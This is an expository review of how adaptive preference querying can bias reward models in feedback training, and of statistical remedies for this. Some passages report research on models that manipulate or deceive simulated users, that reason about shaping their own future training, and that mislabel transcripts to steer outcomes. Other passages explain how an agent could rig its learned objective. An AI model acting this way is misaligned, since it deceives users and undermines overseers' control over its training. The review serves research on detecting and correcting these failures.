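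As a trait becomes more common, fewer questions also compare a reply that has it with one that lacks it. When the policy draws both replies independently and agrees with probability p, the share of these mixed pairs is 2p(1−p). Out of 1,000 pairs, that is 320 when p is 20% but only 20 when p is 99%. The standard error of the estimated gap grows from about 0.12 to 0.46, nearly as large as the gap itself. Raters who came to dislike the habit only after it became common would have few chances to show it.

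To find out how common a preference for agreement is, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each question and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. When the researchers generated several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others. This supports their account of a single training step, but the reward model stayed fixed, so it doesn't test the whole loop.

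They also suspect that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt judges the replies, because someone who holds a false belief will tend to prefer the reply that agrees with it. This setup is realistic, since raters for Llama 2 wrote their own prompts, but the researchers say they have not tested the idea.

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against runaway amplification. The researchers gave models one of seven traits, such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism, and repeatedly trained new models on their predecessors' outputs. When the models imitated those outputs, the trait usually stayed constant or faded. In tests using free-form documents, only 12 of 270 runs met the researchers' criterion for growth, an increase of at least 15 points on a 100-point scale.

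The result was different with preference training, where each cycle of DPO used replies from the latest model as preferred and replies from the initial model as rejected. The trait grew reliably when each cycle continued from the previous model, but mostly didn't when training restarted from the initial one. This agrees with the arithmetic above and with Wolf and colleagues, who found that restarting from the original policy was the most robust choice.

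The DPO experiment used no human raters and assumed that people always prefer the newest model's replies. Real raters might have stopped the traits from growing, since some of the models with the strongest traits wrote short, repetitive sentences. The experiment therefore shows how fast a trait can grow if preferences keep favouring it, but not whether real people's preferences would keep favouring it.

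### When would choosing the questions pay?

A system has something to gain from its choice of questions if the answers determine its objective and it then earns reward under that objective. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analyse this case. They define a learning process as a rule that takes everything an agent has done and observed, called a history h, and gives a probability for each possible reward function R. Before the agent acts, the reward function it can expect to end up with under a policy π is

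$$\sum_{h}P(h\mid\pi)\sum_{R}P(R\mid h)\,R$$

The process is riggable if this average depends on the policy, which lets the agent push the result in a direction it chooses. It is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment determine the right reward function (or its probability) and the agent's actions only reveal those facts. Otherwise it is influenceable.

Their main example is a child who will become either a banker or a doctor and asks one parent which to choose. The parent's answer settles the matter. Banking is easier, so the child earns 10 as a banker under the banker's reward function, but only 1 as a doctor under the doctor's. What the child can gain by choosing whom to ask depends on how the parents would answer:

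- If the parents always agree, and both answers are equally likely, the process is uninfluenceable. Asking either parent reveals the same fact.
- If the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable. The child can pick a career by picking a parent, and will ask the mother even if that costs 1 point under both reward functions, because 9 is still more than 1.
- If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the process is unriggable but influenceable. The chance of "banker" is 50% whichever parent the child asks, yet half the time the choice of parent changes the result.

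The coin-toss case can still go wrong. In a small grid world, the father stood closer to the agent than the mother did, and the agent lost 0.1 points per step. The best policy under the learning process was to ask the father, which had an expected reward of 5.2. When the researchers treated the mother's answer as correct, the same policy averaged only 2.45, compared with 5.0 for an agent that always asked her.

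An agent may also gain by not asking. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the learning process still gave the two careers even odds until the agent asked, so the agent skipped the question and pursued the banker's money. It scored 4.9 points by its own estimate, but −0.1 under the doctor's reward function.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, since actions that only reveal facts can't change those facts on average. The converse is only partly true. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process gives the same expected reward function, after every history, as some uninfluenceable process on a large enough set of possible environments, but this equivalent process can be strange. In the coin-toss case, one version treats two answers of "banker" as evidence for 1.5 times the banker's reward function minus half the doctor's, which neither parent recommended.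 An agent with an unriggable process may therefore not learn what anyone meant to teach it.

They add that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs, as they can when feedback training happens in repeated rounds. But riggability only means that steering is possible, and their analysis assumes an agent that deliberately plans for the reward function it will end up with.

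### What a correct learner rules out

A learner that applies Bayes' theorem with a correct model of people's answers can't be steered on average. Suppose that half of all users prefer short answers and half prefer long ones, and that a user answers a question about this correctly 80% of the time. The learner starts with a belief of 0.5 that the user prefers short answers. If the user says "short", it moves to 0.8, and if the user says "long", it moves to 0.2. Both replies are equally likely, so the average is

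$$0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.2=0.5$$

A question that people answer correctly 95% of the time moves the belief to 0.95 or 0.05, and the average is again 0.5. Repeating a question only after an unwelcome answer doesn't change the average either. If people answer correctly 80% of the time and the system asks again only when the first answer is "long", the belief ends at 0.8, 0.5 or about 0.06, with probabilities of 50%, 16% and 34%, which still averages 0.5. The system can therefore control how much the learner finds out, but not which way the belief moves on average.

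Now suppose that the system asks the question in a context that makes both kinds of user 10 percentage points more likely to say "short" (context can indeed shift people's answers). Users who prefer short answers now say "short" 90% of the time, and the others do so 30% of the time, for an overall rate of 60%. The result depends on whether the learner knows about the effect:

| Question | Belief after "short" | Belief after "long" | Average belief |
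|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral context | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Biased context, learner ignores it | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Biased context, learner allows for it | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.50 |

Steering therefore requires an error in the learner's model of the answers. Suppose the system can earn 10 under an objective that favours short answers and 5 under one that favours long answers, and its expected score depends on the average belief. The biased context then raises that score from 7.5 to 7.8.

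Asking more questions eventually removes a small bias like this one. The average belief is about 0.59 after three biased questions, 0.55 after ten, and approaches 0.5 after that, because users who prefer long answers still say "long" more often than "short". If the context made those users say "short" more than half the time, more questions would make the learner more confident in the wrong answer.

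The system can also gain by avoiding questions when the learner's starting belief is wrong. Suppose only 20% of users prefer short answers, but the learner starts with a probability of 0.5 that a user does. One neutral question lowers that probability to 0.39 on average, so a system that gets more reward when the learner believes "short" would do better not to ask. The grid-world agent that avoided its parents had the same incentive.

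Ordinary reward models don't meet this safeguard's conditions. Developers usually fit them without modelling context or differences between raters, and a misspecified model's scores depend on which pairs people compare. For instance, with the reward model that considers only length, a system that could earn reward for long replies would gain if the developer kept asking people to compare short replies with medium ones.

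The safeguard also assumes that users' preferences stay fixed. If the system can change what people want, it can choose its own objective even when people answer honestly and the learner interprets their answers correctly. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that existing alignment methods may reward such influence. It compares eight ways of defining alignment when preferences can change and finds that each may either permit undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical.

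An agent that plans for its effect on the learner can help or hurt, depending largely on the quality of the raters' answers. According to Gauthier and colleagues, a policy trained with the missing steering term would tend to avoid outputs that the reward model overrates, because accurate feedback on them would soon lower their scores. But if the feedback can be biased, the same term would reward outputs or contexts that raters will judge too favourably.

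### Drift, selection pressure and planned steering

A system's questions could come to favour its own reward in several ways, and the evidence for them differs. In drift, the policy's outputs change the reward model as a side effect, and any benefit to later scores plays no part in why it produced them. Under selection pressure, training keeps policies because their outputs raised later scores, though the policies need not represent this connection. In planned steering, the system predicts how its behaviour will affect training and acts on that prediction.

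Drift has the most direct support. Standard training moved away from the best output in the simulation, and traits grew under continued DPO, although both experiments simplified the human side of the loop.

Selection pressure exists only if the training procedure gives a policy credit for its effect on later data. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when this happens. It calls an incentive present if a behaviour would improve performance, and revealed if a learner with enough capacity and training would pick up the behaviour. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden.

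One of their tests was a prediction task with two random targets that averaged zero. The best honest prediction was zero for both, but predicting more than 0.5 for one target made the other less variable, and so easier to predict, at the next step. Under ordinary training, learners did not exploit this. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. This could produce high rates of failure, because learners that had made their own future data easier to predict had lower errors when they were compared.

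In a simulated news recommender, population-based training also produced earlier, faster and larger changes in users' interests than ordinary training. Because the simulation was built so that recommendations would change users, the result shows only that the training method can strengthen this effect.

Something similar could happen in feedback training if a developer ran several versions through repeated rounds and continued the ones with the highest learned reward. A version whose outputs had led to a reward model that gives high scores would have an advantage, even if each round's training ignored that effect. Scoring all the versions with one independent reward model would remove much of this advantage. This is an inference from the simpler tests, which involved no preference queries.

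Language models can also learn to influence the people who give feedback. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) trained models on approval from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive them. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved appropriately with everyone else. This is strong evidence that training on approval selects for whatever behavior earns it. But the approval was itself the reward, so the experiment doesn't show models shaping a reward model for later use.

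The nearest evidence for planned steering comes from *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), which found that the language model occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions might affect future versions through training. For instance, it considered that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. In the paper's examples, the goals it was protecting appeared to be ones it thought its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit grew out of reward-seeking during reinforcement learning. The transcripts came from behavioural tests, so they show that the model can reason this way but don't show that it has changed its own training.

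*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which some models mislabelled transcripts to influence what would happen downstream. The researchers were searching for failures, so the result doesn't show how often this happens in practice. The models were also supplying labels, whereas a policy steering through its questions would have to predict how raters would answer them and how the next reward model would generalise from those answers. No published experiment seems to show a model choosing preference queries to change its own objective.

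## How can the distortion be detected and corrected?

Adaptive querying can go wrong in several ways, and a remedy for one fault often does not help with the others. The table lists the main remedy for each fault.

| Fault | Remedy | Where researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| The questions over-represent some cases, and the model can't compensate | Weight each answer by how likely its question was | Feedback training, for changes in the policy; regression and image recognition, for selection rules |
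| Earlier answers determine later questions, so chance errors don't average out | Bias-reduced fitting | Simulated perception tests |
| Earlier questions change later answers | Mix the questions, or include the previous answer in the model | Perception tests |
| The reward model rewards a trait that merely accompanies quality | Add pairs that separate the two | Reward models, with AI-written pairs |
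| Raters make predictable mistakes | Give suspect answers less weight | Feedback training, with simulated mistakes |

### Finding out whether there is a problem

A developer can check a reward model with an audit stream, a set of comparisons drawn at random from the target distribution that the developer never uses to train the model or choose later questions. Testing on held-out comparisons that were chosen adaptively would miss some errors, because those comparisons have the same gaps as the training data. A reward model that is wrong only about pairs the selection rule skips would pass such a test.

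If the reward model agrees with raters about half the time, the standard error of the agreement rate from 1,000 comparisons is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{1000}}\approx0.016$$

or 1.6 percentage points, so only departures of about 3 points or more from an expected rate show clearly. Halving the error takes 4,000 comparisons. It is easier to compare two reward models on the same 1,000 pairs, because most of their predictions coincide. If they pick different winners in 10% of pairs, the difference between their agreement rates has a standard error of about 1 point. For a developer who collects 20,000 labels, an audit of 1,000 adds 5% to the cost.

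The developer can check for exaggerated reward gaps, which agreement rates don't reveal, by finding the single factor that, when multiplied by all the predicted gaps, best fits the audit answers. A factor of 0.83 means the gaps are 20% too large. If the predicted gaps have a standard deviation of 1, 1,000 answers give the factor a standard error of about 0.08, so 20% is roughly the smallest exaggeration that would show clearly.

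The audit should include replies from older policies and other models, because a set written entirely by the current policy will rarely include styles that the policy no longer uses. The developer also needs new audit pairs from time to time, because the policy changes and because repeatedly picking the reward model that does best on the same pairs favors models that scored well by chance.

An audit can show that a reward model is wrong without showing why. To test whether the selection rule is responsible, the developer can fit one model to adaptively chosen pairs and another to the same number of random pairs, then compare both on the audit. If the adaptive model does worse, the developer can collect fresh answers to the same adaptively chosen questions and refit the model, much as the test-twice control does for staircases. If the error disappears, it came from the link between answers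 and later questions. If it remains, that points to the questions themselves or to a model that can't represent people's preferences.

Effects of order need a separate check. A study could randomly assign 1,000 raters to judge a pair after reading several flattering replies, and another 1,000 to judge the same pair after reading plain ones. Separate groups are used because raters who saw the pair twice might remember their first answer. If choices are close to evenly split, the difference between the groups has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, so an effect of about 4.4 points would show clearly.

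The audit can miss a shift that affects every rater. If weeks of reading one policy's replies have changed everyone's standards, the audit answers will have changed too. Sending some audit pairs to people who haven't been rating that policy would help reveal the shift.

### Weighting answers by how the questions were chosen

The simplest correction is to divide the number of times people chose an option by the number of times it was offered. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) uses a smoothed version of this ratio to learn which sound settings people like. If people chose one setting 90 times out of 300 and another 25 times out of 50, the first has more votes, but the second was chosen at a higher rate (50% versus 30%).

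The same idea works for errors in a reward model. Suppose that 80% of the target pairs are easy and 20% are near-ties, and the model picks the wrong winner in 10% of the easy pairs and 40% of the near-ties. Its true error rate is 16%. A selection rule that spends half its queries on near-ties produces an apparent error rate of 25%. Weighting each near-tie by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and each easy pair by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 brings the estimate back to 16%.

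Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, extend this to a rule that changes after every answer and never asks the same question twice. They start with a pool of N unlabelled examples from the target distribution, of which M will get labels. If L_m is the model's loss (a measure of its error) on answer number m, their estimate of the average loss is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}v_mL_m,\qquad v_m=1+\frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m}-1\right)$$

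where q_m is the probability with which the rule picked that question from those still available. Under random selection every weight is 1. With a pool of 1,000 and 100 labels, a first question that was five times as likely as under random selection gets a weight of 0.28, and one that was a fifth as likely gets 4.6. The estimate is right on average for any fixed model, provided that every remaining question had some chance of selection.

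A rule that always picks the top-scoring pair breaks that condition because it gives every other pair a probability of 0. Weighting the recorded answers cannot make up for pairs the rule would never ask about. In the example above, if the rule asked only about near-ties, the formula would in effect count the errors on easy pairs as zero and give an error rate of 8%.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest two ways to add randomness. The rule can turn its scores into probabilities, so that higher-scoring pairs are more likely but not certain to be picked. Or it can pick at random some of the time and take the top pair otherwise. The second method is simple, but weighting then nearly throws away the answers that the selection was meant to obtain. Suppose the pool has 10,000 pairs, the developer collects 1,000 labels, and a tenth of the picks are random. Those 100 or so random picks get weights between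 9 and 10, while the top picks get weights of 0.1 or less. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of answers is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2}$$

where w is the weight on each answer. Here it gives about 110, so the developer has paid for 1,000 answers and ended up with little more than a small audit. Turning scores into probabilities can spread the weights more evenly if the probabilities aren't too extreme.

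The system should record the selection probabilities when it picks each question, because estimating them later may not work well. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) illustrates this in a different setting, where language models' written reasoning was evaluated only on problems the model had solved correctly. This made the reasoning look better than it was. Estimating each problem's chance of inclusion from its number of steps and weighting the problems accordingly removed only 23% to 34% of the error.

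A developer can also plan for the correction from the start. In *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing*, Roy, Ren and Yu (2026) draw each pair at random, with known probabilities that favour uncertain comparisons, and add a correction for cases where the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. On three datasets of language model comparisons, their method needed fewer comparisons than uniform sampling to identify the best model for a prompt. But the task was to choose among a fixed set of models, which is easier than training a policy that keeps writing new outputs.

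### Does weighting improve the trained model?

Removing the bias from a measure of error doesn't always produce a better model. In tests by Farquhar and colleagues, weighting clearly improved a straight line fitted to curved data. But neural networks with about 80,000 parameters, trained to recognise images of digits and clothing, performed about the same or slightly worse with weighting.

Their explanation is that two errors had been cancelling out. A flexible model looks better on its training data than on new cases, because it fits some of the noise. Active selection makes the model look worse, because the rule picks hard cases. Correcting only the second error leaves nothing to offset the first. *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* casts doubt on this explanation. It tested a type of network that overfits little, which should have benefited from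 weighting if the explanation were right, and found no improvement.

Whatever the explanation, these results give developers little reason to expect weighting to improve a large reward model trained on actively selected pairs. There is a stronger case for weighting when no setting of the model can match people's answers, because the weights then determine which pairs the model fits more closely. Weighting is also useful for measuring performance, where Farquhar and colleagues find that it has little downside and usually helps.

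Weighting has worked better in feedback training when used to keep the reward model up to date with a changing policy. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) periodically retrains the reward model on the original comparisons, weighted to represent the current policy's outputs. The policy reached a higher final reward without any new labels, whereas standard training stagnated. This is consistent with the results on images, because the weights corrected a different and possibly much larger mismatch.

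Reweighting old comparisons becomes less reliable as the new policy moves away from the old one. A reply's weight depends on how much more likely it has become under the new policy, and small changes multiply across words. If the new policy makes each of 200 words 5% more likely, the whole reply becomes about 17,000 times as likely, and a few such replies could dominate the fit. Reweighting also can't account for replies that the old policy never wrote. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) instead continually adapts the reward model to the current policy's replies, and reports faster training and better results on a separate evaluation set.

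### Correcting the fit

Even if the questions cover the right cases, a short adaptive test tends to make a psychometric function look too steep. Chaudhuri and Merfeld (2012), in *Signal detection theory and vestibular perception*, reduce this error by fitting the function in repeated steps. At each step, they calculate the average error expected from a small sample and subtract it from the estimate.

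They tested the method on 10,000 simulated experiments per setting, measuring the curve's spread, which is the inverse of its steepness. The true spread was 1, so a lower figure means that the curve is too steep:

| Test | Ordinary fit | Bias-reduced fit |
|---|---|---|
| Staircase, 25 trials | 0.72 | 1.08 |
| Staircase, 50 trials | 0.93 | 1.01 |
| Staircase, 200 trials | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Levels fixed in advance, 50 trials | 1.00 | 1.06 |

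The correction barely changed how much the staircase estimates varied, though it slightly reduced the variation at 25 trials. But when the stimulus levels were fixed in advance, it introduced an error where the ordinary fit had none. Chaudhuri and Merfeld say it is unclear how the small-sample error they subtract relates to the error caused by adaptive questioning. Anyone using the method with a different querying rule should therefore simulate that rule first.

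Chaudhuri and Merfeld's method might carry over to simple reward models. Liu and colleagues point out that fitting a reward model that is a weighted sum of features amounts to a logistic regression on the differences between two outputs' features, and the method also worked for a logistic curve with one feature. The calculation is manageable with 4,096 features, where it involves a matrix with 4,096 rows, but not for a network with billions of adjustable weights. No published study seems to have tried the method on a reward model.

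Kristensen, Bødkergaard and Bibby (2022), in *Estimating psychometric functions from adaptive designs*, don't offer a corrected fit, but they give a formula for the bias. If T is the number of trials at a stimulus level and p̂ is the observed share of "yes" answers there, then

$$\text{bias}=-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(T,\hat p)}{\mathbb{E}[T]}$$

In the earlier test with a faint spot, the experimenter repeats the trial only after a "yes". When p is 0.6, the covariance is 0.192 and the average number of trials is 1.6, so the bias is −0.12. This is why the average estimate was 0.48. Asking more questions or collecting answers in large batches would reduce the bias.

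Their simulations also suggest that the design should depend on what the experimenter wants to know. When people didn't differ, staircases estimated the threshold slightly better than levels fixed in advance, but fixed levels estimated the slope with less overall error. Kristensen and colleagues warn that tiredness and learning could keep the bias from fading as the test gets longer.

None of this helps if the model of people's answers is wrong. The direct remedy is a better model, which may sacrifice little accuracy even when the simpler model was adequate. When Chopin and colleagues allowed the fitted curve to fall as well as rise, their best methods were still just as accurate after 120 trials for observers whose curves only rose. In feedback training, developers can similarly keep all the data and model differences between raters, or learn from comparisons without scoring each response,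 as Nash learning does. Assuming that answers are noisier can also limit the distortion.

### Changing the order of the questions

In 1962, the psychologist Tom Cornsweet proposed mixing two staircases at random, which makes the next stimulus harder to guess and less dependent on the observer's last answer. *Vestibular discrimination results for one subject at one investigated direction (−90°)* (Cuturi and MacNeilage, 2013) shows an example from research on the sense of motion, with one staircase approaching the tested direction from above and the other from below. If the two settled at clearly different levels, the experimenter would know that something was wrong.

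Mixing reduces the error from memory but doesn't remove it. The table uses the earlier example of a person whose last answer shifts the log-odds of the next by 0.4, and assumes a long test with small steps:

| Staircases mixed at random | Person tends to repeat answers | Person tends to switch answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slope 20% too shallow | Slope 20% too steep |
| 2 | 13% too shallow | 7% too steep |
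| 10 | 6% too shallow | 2% too shallow |

With two staircases, the last answer determined the current stimulus only half the time. As the number of staircases grows, the error approaches the 4% flattening that memory causes when questions come in random order.

Developers can give each rater a queue of unrelated prompts in a separate random order. This is easy to do, but the turns within a conversation can't be shuffled. A developer could instead continue some conversations from a randomly chosen reply, though the rater would sometimes have to follow up on the worse one. Shuffling also doesn't help if all the replies in the queue share the same patterns because the same policy wrote them.

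Another approach is to include the previous answer in the model:

$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B+hz)}}$$

Here z is 1 if A resembles the reply the rater chose last, −1 if B does, and 0 otherwise. The developer estimates h along with the scores, then trains the policy on the scores alone. This requires a record of which questions each rater answered and in what order.

Fitting such a model also takes many answers per person. *Adaptation and serial choice bias for low-level visual features are unaltered* fitted psychometric functions with a term for a general bias towards one answer, but had to pool participants because some had too few trials for a good individual fit. Pooling can hide the effect of previous answers. If half the raters tend to repeat their choices and half tend to switch, the pooled previous-answer term, h, could come out near zero even though most answers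 depend on the one before.

### Dealing with misleading answers

If a reward model favours bulleted lists only because careful replies tend to contain them, the developer can create the pairs the policy rarely writes. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses a language model to add an unwanted trait to the worse reply in an existing pair while changing as little else as possible. An AI judge then checks that the other reply is still better and doesn't have the trait. This produced between 528 and 811 usable pairs for each of three reward models. However, the developer has to know which trait to target, and the AI judge may share the reward model's biases.

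*Patterning in Practice* (2026) keeps the existing training pairs but changes their weights. It estimates how increasing a pair's weight would affect the reward model's performance on different parts of a benchmark, then retrains the model with weights chosen to reduce its reliance on surface features. Unlike importance weighting, this method doesn't require selection probabilities, but the result depends on whether the benchmark measures what the developer cares about.

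A different method discounts answers that look like mistakes. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, ask a language model to estimate the probability D that a known cognitive bias influenced a rater's choice. An example is judging that a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. They then multiply the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry formula by

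$$w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(t-D)}}$$

where t is the level of suspicion at which w falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. With k = 10 and t = 0.5, an answer with a D of 0.1 gets a w of 0.98 and one with a D of 0.9 gets 0.02. When the two replies have equal scores, the second answer has about a fiftieth of the first one's influence on the reward model.

The researchers tested this by training a reward model and then a policy. They simulated the answers, with the biased option winning three times out of four. On the larger of two datasets, the trained policy gave the correct answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before training and about 1.7% after training with a fixed w.

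The method depends on how well the judge recognises each bias. For the 21 types of bias on which the judge was more than 85% accurate, the policy was over 80 points more accurate than with a fixed w. For the four types on which the judge was less than 55% accurate, the gain was at most 1 point. The researchers also needed 20 labelled examples of each bias to find out where the judge's verdicts were wrong.

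These questions had known correct answers, which most preference questions don't. The judge also sees only the pair and the rater's choice, so it can't tell whether an earlier question influenced the answer. And because the discount depends on which reply the rater chose, it carries the same risk as filtering out answers that a model disagrees with. Suppose 70 of 100 raters prefer reply A, and the judge mistakes their preference for a bias. If their answers count for a fifth as much as the others, A has the equivalent of 14 votes against 30, and the reward model learns to prefer B.
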